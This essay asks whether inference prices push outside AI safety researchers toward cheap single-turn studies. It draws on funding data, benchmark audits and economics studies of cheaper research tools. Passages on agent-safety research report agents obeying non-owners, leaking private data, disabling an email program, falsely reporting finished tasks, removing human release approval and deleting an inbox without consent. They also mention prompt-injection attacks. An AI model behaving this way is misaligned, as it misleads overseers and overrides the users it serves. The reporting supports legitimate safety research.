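Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

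The foundation also encourages its grantees to be more ambitious, and suggests they could ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries. In July 2026 it gave Epoch AI $600,000 specifically for compute. That would pay for 30 of the $20,000 studies, or about 3,500 typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hacking test, at $168 each.

We cannot tell from the totals how much goes on inference, because they also cover salaries, security work and training programmes, and Coefficient Giving does not publish a separate figure for tokens. But inference would need only a small share, since 2% of $1 billion is $20 million, enough for a thousand agent studies on GPT-6 Astra.

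UK AISI leads a smaller effort, the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners have brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The money is meant to cover people, time and compute. Even if all of it went to the first 60 projects, they would average £450,000 each. The three projects the announcement describes are mostly about theory and training methods, so they may not need many agent runs.

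More than 800 teams and individuals applied for those 60 grants, so about 7 percent succeeded. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down good proposals, and its advice about larger budgets is for the strongest of its existing grantees. The field as a whole can easily afford agent studies, but that doesn't help a newcomer whose application has failed. A small fund that gave grants of $5,000 to $20,000 for tokens, without requiring a university post, would remove the constraint for many of these people, though that doesn't mean their studies would be worth the money.

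Funders have to find those people first. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide. Coefficient Giving says its staff's time is the main limit on its impact, and it has simplified its approval process so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, but the recipient had won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, so the grant is weak evidence of how long an unknown student would wait.

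More money can pay for more grantmakers, but recruiting and training them takes time. Money also can't speed up credit programmes with quarterly deadlines. If a researcher waits four months for credits, the model they planned to study may no longer be the newest.

### Access that researchers can't buy

Anyone can pay to test a model that is already on sale, but outside testers need the developer's cooperation to test one before release. In those cases, money often isn't the first limit they reach.

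In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Several groups often have to share one connection to the model, and they hit its usage cap before they can finish a thorough test.

This affects long tasks most. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. A tester who could run only one attempt at a time would complete about four in a week, for around $1,700, and spending another $100,000 would not make time for a fifth. In the same week, the tester could probably send thousands of short questions. So a tight deadline can push researchers toward single-turn experiments even when tokens are free.

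Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to testers' dependence on companies, which open their unreleased models voluntarily. Testers "have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. This dependence explains the short windows and limited access well, but it explains the cost of benchmarks less well. Even if the law guaranteed access, a long test would still use a lot of tokens, and testers would have to pay for them unless the law made the company do so.

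Building an evaluation can be expensive before anyone pays for inference. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million.

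Outside testers may also lack information about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that evaluators rarely, if ever, see a model's training data, internal workings or full reasoning. A researcher who pays for 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning on every turn still can't read them to find out why the agent did something. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels for how much of the model outside evaluators can use, what they learn about it and how long they have. Researchers can't buy this access, so companies or regulators would have to adopt such standards.

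Government institutes also face questions of control. Adan and colleagues looked at three joint testing exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In the 2025 exercise on agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that Kenya ran any models. There is also no record that Canada, a far richer country, ran models in any of the three exercises. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to run models, but national income doesn't explain the whole pattern.

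### Skill and supervision

Researchers who study agents also have to build a simulated office or network, keep it running and read long logs to work out what went wrong. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise juniors. Even organisations with money to hire could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before the quality of supervision fell.

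Coding agents can write much of the software for an experiment. But the people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers got more out of these tools because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted it. For a student with a weak supervisor, a larger token budget could just pay for more runs of a faulty experiment.

Money helps here, but slowly. Higher salaries can attract experienced engineers from industry, and long grants let people stay in one place and learn. Cheap computing makes little difference on its own, as a medical study among the African projects shows. The whole study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, but researchers elsewhere designed the evaluation and analysed the results. Adan and colleagues concluded that the African sites lacked expertise, institutional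 capacity and authority over the evaluation.

### What researchers say about their own limits

No one seems to have recently surveyed outside safety researchers about whether inference costs changed what they studied. In the closest survey, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from running studies with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. Among the 32 technical researchers, the scores were 2.7 and 2.1.

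This ranking may not hold for agent studies. Research with people needs ethics approval and months of recruitment, so time would naturally rank first, whereas an agent study can start as soon as the software works.

The MATS interviews are also inconclusive. The interviewers heard a lot about hiring and skills gaps, but those were the topics they set out to learn about. They also spoke to people who run or fund organisations, and these people are probably the least likely to have given up a study because of a $20,000 bill.

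CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. They named talent more often than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued. But researchers who already used a lot of compute were an exception and said they needed more. Academics were also more likely than people in industry to say that their need for compute was growing faster than their access to it. CSET ran the survey before AI agents were in wide use, and people who want to run thousands of long tasks may have more in common with its heavy users than with its average respondent.

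One student in the study by Bo and colleagues estimated that computational work costs "less than a thousand dollars per paper". A colleague of that student wanted to leave large studies with human participants and go back to benchmarks, which take only a few months. The estimate could mean that computing is too cheap to hold anyone back, or equally that students have already settled on the kinds of experiment $1,000 will buy and stopped considering others.

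## Does the published research lean toward cheap designs?

If inference prices steer researchers toward cheap designs, those who are short of money should be publishing tests of older or smaller models than the best ones on sale, and asking a single question where an agent study would tell them more. Several teams have counted the models and designs used in published papers, but the biggest counts cover fields such as medicine and law, not AI safety.

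### Do researchers test the best models?

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic papers, for work on language models published from January 2022 to April 2026. They kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in medicine, law, coding, education or science and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they compared the most capable model tested with the most capable one the public could use at the time. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score and puts GPT-5 at 150.

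Across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the models used were behind by a median of 10.45 points. That is about a third more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap grew by about 4 points a year.

These figures depend on when each test took place, and only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full text give a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. An estimate that is too late makes the gap look larger, because better models will have come out in the meantime. Among the 746 papers that state their test date and use a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But teams that record the date may take more care to test a current model, so the median gap could be larger for the other papers.

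Part of the gap comes from what the paper calls tier lag. Developers often release a large model and a cheaper, weaker one at about the same time. A study has tier lag if it tested the weaker model when the larger one was already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The two models must have come out within 90 days of each other, so that an old model doesn't count as a cheap one.

Tier lag, the gap between the model a paper tested and a better one from the same company, is the closest these data come to showing an effect of price. Both models are usually available through the same account, so slow publishing and lack of access explain little of the gap. But Gringras and Salahshoor tested for tier lag only among papers where a better model from the same company existed, which makes some gap almost inevitable, and they warn that a positive result isn't enough to establish the effect.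 A researcher might also pick the smaller model because patients or students use it for free.

The paper mentions cost, access and publication delay as possible reasons for researchers' choice of models, but doesn't test these explanations. We also can't tell how many teams turned reasoning off to save money, because only 21 percent of full-text papers on reasoning models report whether it was on.

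Price was part of the reason Gringras and Salahshoor switched models for sorting the papers and extracting the details, but their research question stayed the same. They had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini and instead used a DeepSeek model that cost about 7 percent as much per token. They then checked the DeepSeek model's answers against those of other models, including Claude Opus.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) used a simpler measure on 11,628 medical papers. It took the newest model named in each title or abstract and counted the time from that model's release to the paper's publication. The average lag rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that rise is automatic, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had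 kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the lag would have reached almost 33 months. They moved to newer models at a little over half the speed needed to keep the lag constant.

Randomised trials were especially far behind. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this lag comes from the choice of model rather than the length of the research. Among studies of models that were still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other papers. Trials differed in that 62 percent of them tested a discontinued model.

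That argument is weaker than it looks because the comparison removes many of the trials in which delay caused the problem, leaving only 22. A trial that began in 2023 with a then-current model and reported in 2025 might well fall in the discontinued group because it was slow.

Neither audit sampled AI safety research. A doctor who tests a chatbot on exam questions may not care much whether it is the newest, but safety researchers often want the newest model because it may be the first to show a new danger. Several of the safety studies described earlier used leading models. The audits make it plausible that outsiders often test second-best models, but they can't show that safety researchers do so or that price is the reason.

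### What safety benchmarks look like

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks from machine-learning, language and ethics conferences and from preprints. They read each one and recorded how it worked:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
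| Reports mainly a pass or fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Takes one isolated answer per prompt | 143 | 68% |

Only the last row has much to do with inference costs. Even an expensive agent test can have the features in the other three rows. Those rows support the complaint that testing is too narrow, but spending more on tokens wouldn't necessarily broaden it.

The 68 percent figure is evidence of a lean toward single-turn designs, but it doesn't measure their share of recent AI safety research. Yu and colleagues define safety broadly, as preventing any harm from AI, so their list includes tests of fairness in medical imaging and of gender bias in how software interprets pronouns. WinoBias, one of the pronoun tests, dates from 2018, when researchers had no language-model agents to study. The team also stopped adding benchmarks once new ones no longer revealed new patterns. This is a sensible way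 to find common problems, but it doesn't produce a representative sample, and the team describes its exact counts as indicative. Their results table gives no years, so readers can't use it to check whether single-turn designs are becoming less common.

A smaller comparison gives a lower share. *Boiling the Frog: A Multi-Turn Benchmark for Agentic Safety* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 other benchmarks and marks whether each uses several turns and a realistic environment. Fifteen of the 33 (45 percent) don't use several turns, and 13 have a realistic environment. Without the six benchmarks that mainly measure ability, 15 of 27 (56 percent) don't use several turns. The authors chose the list to show where their own benchmark fits in, so these shares are no more representative than the 68 percent.

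Coders can also disagree about what counts as single-turn. Yu and colleagues say that HarmBench, the set of harmful requests described earlier, goes beyond a single turn, but Bisconti and colleagues don't mark it as multi-turn. The disagreement may come from HarmBench's automated attacks, which can try many prompts before one works.

Even an accurate figure for the share of studies that are cheap wouldn't show that researchers run too many of them. Suppose 68 of every 100 studies send 4,000 short prompts to GPT-6 Astra, at $120 per study, and the other 32 run 4,000 agent tasks, at $20,000 per study. The agent studies would then account for almost 99 percent of the inference spending. The same literature can therefore lean heavily toward cheap designs by number of papers and toward expensive ones by money spent. Real studies vary much more than this example, and a benchmark with several turns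 may be just a short conversation.

### Agent tests are multiplying, but few are long

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It includes only tests of models that could use tools, run code or interact with an environment, so it shows what kind of agent tests researchers build but not how much safety research is single-turn.

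In 34 of the 40, the agent works in what the authors call a sandbox, an isolated setting that often has simplified or imitation tools. Four use containers, which are sealed-off computing environments where the agent can use real software. One has the agent use live websites. In the last, ToolEmu, a second language model simulates the tools' responses.

The authors also recorded how much power each benchmark gives the agent. Most allow only a fixed set of tools. The final column below shows how many give the agent a broad range of tools or have it plan on its own with a lasting memory.

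| Year | Agent-safety benchmarks | Container or live setting | Broad tools or independent planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 21 | 3 | 8 |
| Early 2026 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Researchers are clearly publishing more agent tests and giving the agents more freedom, but the settings haven't become more realistic. The counts are small, and some of the benchmarks are classified generously. Two in the last column, PoisonedRAG and SafeRAG, test systems that look up documents to answer questions, which is very different from an agent doing office work. Without them, the counts in that column are 0, 1, 7 and 3, which still rise overall.

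None of these categories measures cost directly. Token costs depend mostly on the number of turns, and an agent in a simple sandbox can run for 200 turns while one in a container may finish in five. ToolEmu even uses extra tokens to save time, by having a model simulate the tools. According to Li and colleagues, testing this way takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox, though nearly a third of the failures it flags are false alarms. Researchers who mainly wanted to save on inference wouldn't have chosen that design.

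The survey's best evidence for the streetlight worry is about long runs. It found no benchmark that systematically measures how an agent's safety changes over extended use, and none that tests whether agents lose instructions during long runs. Long-running agents are prone to this because the scaffold may summarise a history that is too long for the model to read, and the summary can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The survey cites a user whose agent started deleting her inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval.

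A researcher could look for this by letting agents run until their histories fill up, which is expensive. It would be cheaper to set a lower limit on the history, so that the scaffold has to summarise after ten turns instead of 200. So cost alone doesn't explain why the survey found no such benchmark.

Different safety benchmarks can produce opposite results. Li and colleagues compared models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the most dangerous model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, with an unsafe score of 0.74, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.06. On AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, Grok had the lowest attack success rate at 0.40, and attacks on Claude succeeded every time. A field that relies on any one kind of test could therefore easily reach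 the wrong conclusion about which models are safe. The comparison doesn't show that long studies are better than short ones, because all four benchmarks involve agents.

### Outsiders do run long agent studies

Researchers outside the leading companies have run some ambitious agent studies. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a mostly academic team led from Northeastern University ran six agents for two weeks. Each had its own virtual machine, with email, a chat service, persistent memory and a command line. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

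Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away private information and spread unsafe practices to each other. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without checking whether the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

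The team wanted to know whether such failures could happen at all, and one clear example is enough for that, so the study didn't need thousands of runs. It can't show how often the failures happen, because that would take many repeats of the same situation, and those repeats make agent studies expensive.

People's time may have cost more than tokens in this study, but that is hard to judge without a figure for the inference bill. If each of the 20 researchers spent two full days on it, their time would be worth about $12,000 at the rate MATS pays its fellows. Free tokens would have done little to reduce the team's work installing missing software, repairing scheduled tasks that didn't run, and helping the agents open email accounts.

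*Boiling the Frog*, by Bisconti and colleagues from universities and smaller organisations, took a more controlled approach. Its benchmark has 157 sequences of office requests. Most start with harmless file edits and later include a dangerous request, such as removing the human approval required before a company releases an AI model. The agent fails only if it changes the file in the forbidden way. Across nine models, the agents failed in 44.4 percent of the scored cases.

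At least three of those nine models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Seed 2.0 Lite) came from their developers' cheaper lines. Multi-turn experiments cost much less on cheaper models, though that may not be why the researchers chose these. If prices influence outside researchers, they may affect the choice of model more than the length of the task.

Agent benchmarks also tend to have fewer items than large question sets. ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets, has 40 scenarios, each with two versions. OpenAgentSafety and APEX-Harm have fewer than 400 tasks each. Using fewer tasks lowers inference costs, but realistic scenarios also take a long time to write, so a team with unlimited tokens might not write many more.

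These examples show that some outsiders can afford long agent studies, but many more researchers might run them if tokens were cheaper.

### Other reasons for choosing simple designs

Publication delay partly explains why papers cover older models, because a paper that takes a year to appear will describe last year's model whatever the team's budget. It doesn't explain the 3.52-point gap, which compares models available on the day of the test. It also doesn't explain why researchers would choose a single prompt over a long task, except that many benchmarks still in use date from before agents worked well.

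Ease of scoring probably matters more than inference cost. A program can check a multiple-choice answer instantly, and a judge model can read a short reply for a fraction of a cent. But someone may have to read an agent's whole log to work out why it deleted a file on turn 43. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks, 28 score the agent with fixed rules. Their designers were willing to run agents and still chose simple scoring, so the appeal of easy scoring doesn't seem to depend on cheap inference.

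Simple designs are also easier to control and repeat. Bisconti and colleagues gave their agents just three tools, for listing, reading and writing files. They explain that browsers, databases and messaging would have made the test more realistic but added more sources of variation. Another team can rerun their 157 sequences on a new model, but could not exactly repeat two weeks of improvised conversations between 20 researchers and six agents.

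Interpretability researchers use small models for a different reason. They study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, so they need to download the model, which rules out most of the best ones. They would use open-weight models even if OpenAI and Anthropic made their tokens free. Picking a small open-weight model over a large one does save them money, but on graphics cards and memory, so cheaper tokens wouldn't affect the saving.

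Usage limits, which affect long tasks most, can also hinder testing of models that are already public. Li and colleagues couldn't finish testing Llama 4 Maverick on AgentHarm because they kept hitting rate limits.

Some questions also don't need an agent. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a weapon can ask it. If many safety researchers are interested in questions like this, the literature will contain many single-turn experiments for good reasons unrelated to cost.

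One way to test the price explanation would be to compare safety papers from the companies that build leading models with outsiders' papers on the same topic. Those companies don't pay list prices to run their own models, so if price is the main reason for short tasks, their papers should use longer ones. If their papers are just as likely to be single-turn, ease of scoring or habit is a better explanation. None of these counts makes that comparison, but Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues have released their data, so somebody could add the affiliations fairly easily. The comparison would not isolate the effect of price, because company researchers also have better access, more engineers and different goals.

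### How to isolate the effect of price

The most direct test is to give some researchers free inference and see whether they change their designs. Comparing each team's work before and after a grant of credits could be misleading, because researchers often apply for credits after they have already decided to run an expensive study. Their designs would then change after the grant even if the credits didn't influence that decision.

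A funder could avoid this by choosing at random among applicants it rated about equally. Before the draw, each applicant would describe the study they would run with their existing budget and the one they would run with, say, $20,000 in credits. A year later, someone would record what each team had done, including projects that never became papers. The comparison would focus on the number of turns, the model's tier, the number of repeats and the research question.

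A third group could get the same amount in cash. If people given credits run long agent studies but people given cash hire an assistant, then tokens were not what researchers needed most. This comparison would also help funders, who can usually offer either.

Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose 30 percent of teams would run a long agent study without help, and credits raise this to 50 percent. Detecting the difference with 80 percent reliability would take about 93 teams in each group. At $20,000 per team, credits for one group would cost about $1.9 million. A programme that already gives out credits would spend little extra, because it would only need to randomise some of its awards and follow up on the teams it turned down.

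None of the audits and surveys above includes a comparison like this, so they can't separate the effect of price from other explanations. Economists have made similar comparisons in other sciences, using cases where the price of a research input suddenly fell.

MATS may also have created a rough natural experiment. Technical fellows in winter 2027 can get nearly four times the weekly compute budget of the summer 2026 group. If price was keeping fellows from running more long agent studies on the best models, the winter projects should include more of them. Newer models and lower token prices could cause the same increase, so a fair test would compare the change at MATS with the change at a fellowship whose compute budget stayed the same over those months.

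## When research inputs get cheaper, do scientists change what they study?

Economists have studied three research tools that suddenly became much cheaper: engineered mice, satellite images and motion-sensing cameras. In each case, the cost fell for reasons largely unrelated to the plans of the scientists using the tool.

### Engineered mice

In the 1980s, biologists learned to give mice specific genetic faults, which made diseases such as cancer much easier to study. DuPont controlled the patents on two of the methods. Cre-lox switches a chosen gene on or off in one tissue, and the Onco method inserts a gene that causes cancer. Scientists who wanted to share mice made with either method needed a licence from DuPont, which required them to pay a fee, report to the company every year, and give it rights over any commercial product from the work.

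The US National Institutes of Health negotiated much easier terms for academics, which applied to Cre-lox mice from July 1998 and to Onco mice from a year later. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers under these terms only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used these agreements to test whether easier access changes what scientists study. Biologists who create a new mouse publish an article about it, and later users cite that article, so the citations show who used the mouse and for what. But citations also rise and fall as an article ages, so the team compared the Cre-lox and Onco articles with articles about mice that the agreements didn't cover. Most of these were "knock-out" mice, which have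 a disabled gene.

This is called a difference-in-differences design because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose an Onco article goes from 20 citations a year to 18 after the agreement, while similar knock-out articles fall from 20 to 14 over the same years. Without the agreement, the Onco article would probably have fallen to 14 too, so the agreement's estimated effect is four extra citations a year, an increase of 29 percent. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and the team found no significant difference between their underlying trends.

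In his lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016), Aghion gave estimates based on 2,171 mouse articles, of which 130 were about Cre-lox or Onco mice:

| Yearly citations | Change due to the agreements |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| From senior authors new to that mouse | +38% |
| From senior authors who had cited it before | +14% (could be chance) |
| With keywords new to that mouse | +26% |
| With keywords already linked to it | −8% (could be chance) |
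| In journals new to that mouse | +38% |
| In journals that had cited it before | +20% |

Most of the growth came from new people and new topics, while existing users changed much less. The overall effect grew from 22 percent in the first few years to 43 percent later. In the 2008 version of the paper, Murray and colleagues used a slightly different sample and found a similar pattern, with increases of 28 percent among new senior authors and 11 percent among existing ones.

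Some authors who were new to a particular mouse may have been experienced mouse geneticists who would otherwise have used a knock-out mouse, and that work might have been just as original. So the study shows that easier access changed which tools scientists adopted, and that they used those tools for new purposes. It is weaker evidence that biology as a whole became more varied.

The agreements changed legal terms as well as costs, and comparing Onco mice with Cre-lox mice gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit that breeds and distributes research mice, had already been supplying Onco mice in defiance of DuPont's terms, so the agreement for those mice mainly removed a legal threat. The Cre-lox agreement also made the mice far easier to get. Citations rose by 27 percent for Onco and 47 percent for Cre-lox. Legal worries may therefore account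 for a large part of the effect, but the difference between the two figures is uncertain because there were only 28 Cre-lox articles.

### Satellite images and a games camera

Landsat, a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972, is closer to a pure test of price. A private company ran it from 1985 to 1995, charged $4,400 per image, and banned buyers from sharing the images. When the US government then took the programme back, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could pass images on for free. A typical study looked at three places at two points in time, so the price of its six images fell from $26,400 to $15,000. The lower figure is about the price of 4,000 agent runs on one of today's best models.

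*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) compares parts of the world that had many good satellite images with parts that had few because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper images should make more difference where there are more of them. After 1995, the number of papers about well-covered areas roughly tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold. These ratios sound more dramatic than they are, because the starting numbers were tiny, averaging 0.15 papers per area per year.

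Growth was strongest outside the top 50 universities and outside rich countries. Scientists new to Landsat also brought in new subjects. Their papers contained an average of 2.49 words that had not appeared in earlier Landsat abstracts, compared with 1.73 for established users. One new subject was a freshwater snail that spreads a parasitic disease in China. But Nagaraj and colleagues call their estimates of geographic variety descriptive rather than causal, and their counts of new words also lack a comparison group. The evidence that cheap images led to more research is therefore stronger than the evidence that they broadened it.

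In the third case, the price fell much further. Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for its games console, in November 2010 for $150. Earlier depth-sensing cameras cost between $10,000 and $20,000. Within a week, a student had written software that connected the Kinect to an ordinary computer, and engineers were soon using the camera for research.

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) compared researchers who worked on motion sensing with similar researchers who didn't, before and after the launch of Microsoft's Kinect, a low-cost motion sensor. After the launch, researchers already in the field published 9 percent more papers than their matches and covered 8 percent more topics. Newcomers to the field published 65 percent more papers than their matches and covered 65 percent more topics.

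The figures for newcomers are probably inflated, because Furman and Teodoridis counted people as newcomers if they began publishing on motion sensing after the Kinect came out. This method selects for researchers who were branching out anyway. The smaller figures for established researchers are more trustworthy, since the team could identify them before the launch.

Price may not have been the main reason for either increase. The Kinect also did much of the image processing that had previously required specialist programming, and Furman and Teodoridis think it would have had roughly the same effect at the old price, though they acknowledge that the low price may have encouraged newcomers to experiment. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, an earlier paper by Teodoridis, found that the Kinect reduced research teams' need for motion-sensing specialists and made it easier for specialists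 from other areas to take part.

### How one good result can stop a search

Cheaper tools seem to have led researchers to study a wider range of topics in all three cases. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to show that free information about which projects work can have the opposite effect.

In each of two rounds, researchers take turns choosing among projects that may be poor, decent or excellent. After the first round, everyone sees how the chosen projects turned out, so in the second they can all switch to the best one found. Several researchers can work on the same project without reducing each other's reward.

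One of the paper's examples has five researchers and five projects. Each project has a 70 percent chance of being poor (worth 0), a 10 percent chance of being decent (worth 6) and a 20 percent chance of being excellent (worth 15), so an untried project is worth 3.6 on average. If nobody knows anything about the projects, the researchers lose nothing by spreading out, and there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of the five projects is excellent. Each researcher's expected earnings are 3.6 in the first round and about 11 in the second, or 14.6 in total.

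Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is decent. A researcher who picks it twice is sure to get 12. One who tries something else first loses 2.4 in the first round, getting 3.6 instead of 6, and gains an average of only 1.8 in the second, from a 20 percent chance of finding a project worth 9 more. So all five researchers pick the decent project, nobody discovers an excellent one, and each ends up with 12 instead of 14.6.

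All five researchers do worse because whoever explores bears the whole loss but gets only part of the benefit. If one of them tried a new project, that person would lose 0.6 on average, but the other four would gain an average of 1.8 each, because they could switch to the project if it turned out to be excellent. No one wants to take the loss, so the group misses a net gain of 6.6. A funder could leave everyone better off by paying one researcher slightly more than 0.6 to explore.

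This happens only when excellent projects are neither too rare nor too common. If they are very rare, the group is right to stay with the decent project, and if they are common, people will look for them anyway. Competition also weakens the effect, because some researchers have to look elsewhere when late arrivals get little or no reward.

To see whether people behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 participants, recruited mainly from students in Vienna, play the game in groups of five. Each of five mountains held a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, from least to most valuable. In some rounds, the players could see one of the gems before they started. When that gem was a ruby, they explored far fewer mountains, and their chance of finding a diamond in rounds that had one fell by 56 percent compared with rounds where they saw nothing. Their earnings fell by only 5 percent, because rubies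 still earned them money. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference. The effect on discoveries was weaker when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and it disappeared when only one could.

### Decent genes and missed breakthroughs

The same team looked for this pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease, where scientists have more than 19,000 genes to choose from. In 1982, researchers linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to a gene that looked moderately promising. The link drew attention away from other candidates, and nobody identified the true cause until 1999. When early work on Gardner syndrome, a colon disease, turned up only weak leads, researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

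Hoelzemann and colleagues compared thousands of diseases using a database that scores how strongly the evidence links each gene to each disease. In their main result, diseases whose best lead by 2000 was a moderately promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs came 2.8 years later on average. A simpler comparison, which controls for the type of disease and the number of publications, puts the differences at 11 percentage points and 1.7 years.

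Some diseases may have no excellent gene to find, so the team looked separately at diseases where someone had found one by 2019. Early moderate leads were still associated with longer delays. A harder problem is that the database gives a gene a higher score when more sources support its link to the disease, so a "breakthrough" may partly reflect how much attention the gene received.

In its other check, the one most relevant to inference prices, the team looked at human genes that are cheaper to study because they have a counterpart in mice. These genes appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier than others, and scientists were 27 percent more likely to have studied them before 2000. There were fewer breakthroughs and longer delays for diseases where an unusually large share of these genes happened to be moderately promising.

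Scientists began with what was cheap to study, found something fairly good, and stopped looking, which is very close to what critics fear in AI safety. But low cost may not be the only reason they studied genes with mouse counterparts first. Those genes may also attract attention because they are important to basic biology.

### What would happen if inference became cheap?

If AI safety followed the pattern of the mouse study, subsidised inference would lead to more agent studies. Many would come from people who had never run one and who would ask new questions. Teams that already run agents would change less, so a funder who judged the subsidy only by its existing grantees' later work would miss most of the benefit.

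Cheaper tokens alone would probably have a smaller effect than the 30 percent increase in the mouse study. Besides lowering the price, the mouse agreements removed requirements to send the developer annual reports and hand over rights to discoveries. People who rent public models don't face those requirements, so cheaper tokens would remove only the obstacle of price. Credits with eligibility rules and quarterly deadlines would reduce the obstacles even less than cheaper tokens would.

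The Landsat results suggest that cheaper inference would help researchers at poorer institutions most, and that some of them would study problems wealthier groups overlook, such as how agents handle fraud in African languages. The results also suggest that sharing data would be a cheaper way to help. Landsat users could share images after 1995, so one purchase could serve many studies. Similarly, a team that spends $20,000 on agent runs could publish the complete logs. Others could search them for behaviour the first team hadn't considered, though they couldn't change the experiment.

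If the Kinect is the better comparison, free tools would help more than free tokens. A simulated office that requires no specialist programming might attract more newcomers than a $20,000 credit, because newcomers could start working on their own questions immediately.

The streetlight model gives a less hopeful prediction. In AI safety, the decent project might be a well-known set of harmful requests, which a researcher can run on the latest models and be fairly sure of a paper. The deterrent to trying something new is mostly the risk of ending up without a paper. Three months' pay for a MATS fellow is $19,200, about as much as the 4,000 agent runs, so free tokens would remove only about half the cost of a failed project. If inference became cheaper for everyone, many researchers might run the same test set on more models. A subsidy reserved for untested questions would do more to change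 their choices, much like paying the explorer in the model.

Cheap agent runs could even create a new streetlight effect. If the first subsidised teams all used the same simulated office and got moderately interesting results, other teams would have good reason to use it too. The genetics study found this kind of herding in the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists, but no significant effect in the quarter with the most. The field might therefore become less prone to herding as it grows, if researchers compete to be first and get little credit for repeating others' work.

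Anthropic sharply cut its price for cached text between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which makes long agent runs cheaper but has much less effect on short prompts. Researchers could use this change to test some of these predictions by comparing the share of safety papers that use long tasks on Fable models before and after the cut with the share on OpenAI's models over the same months. The new model's better performance could also attract researchers, and OpenAI's own price changes would complicate the comparison. Researchers could also check whether any additional agent studies came from newcomers and addressed new questions, as the mouse study would lead us to expect, or mostly reran established tests.

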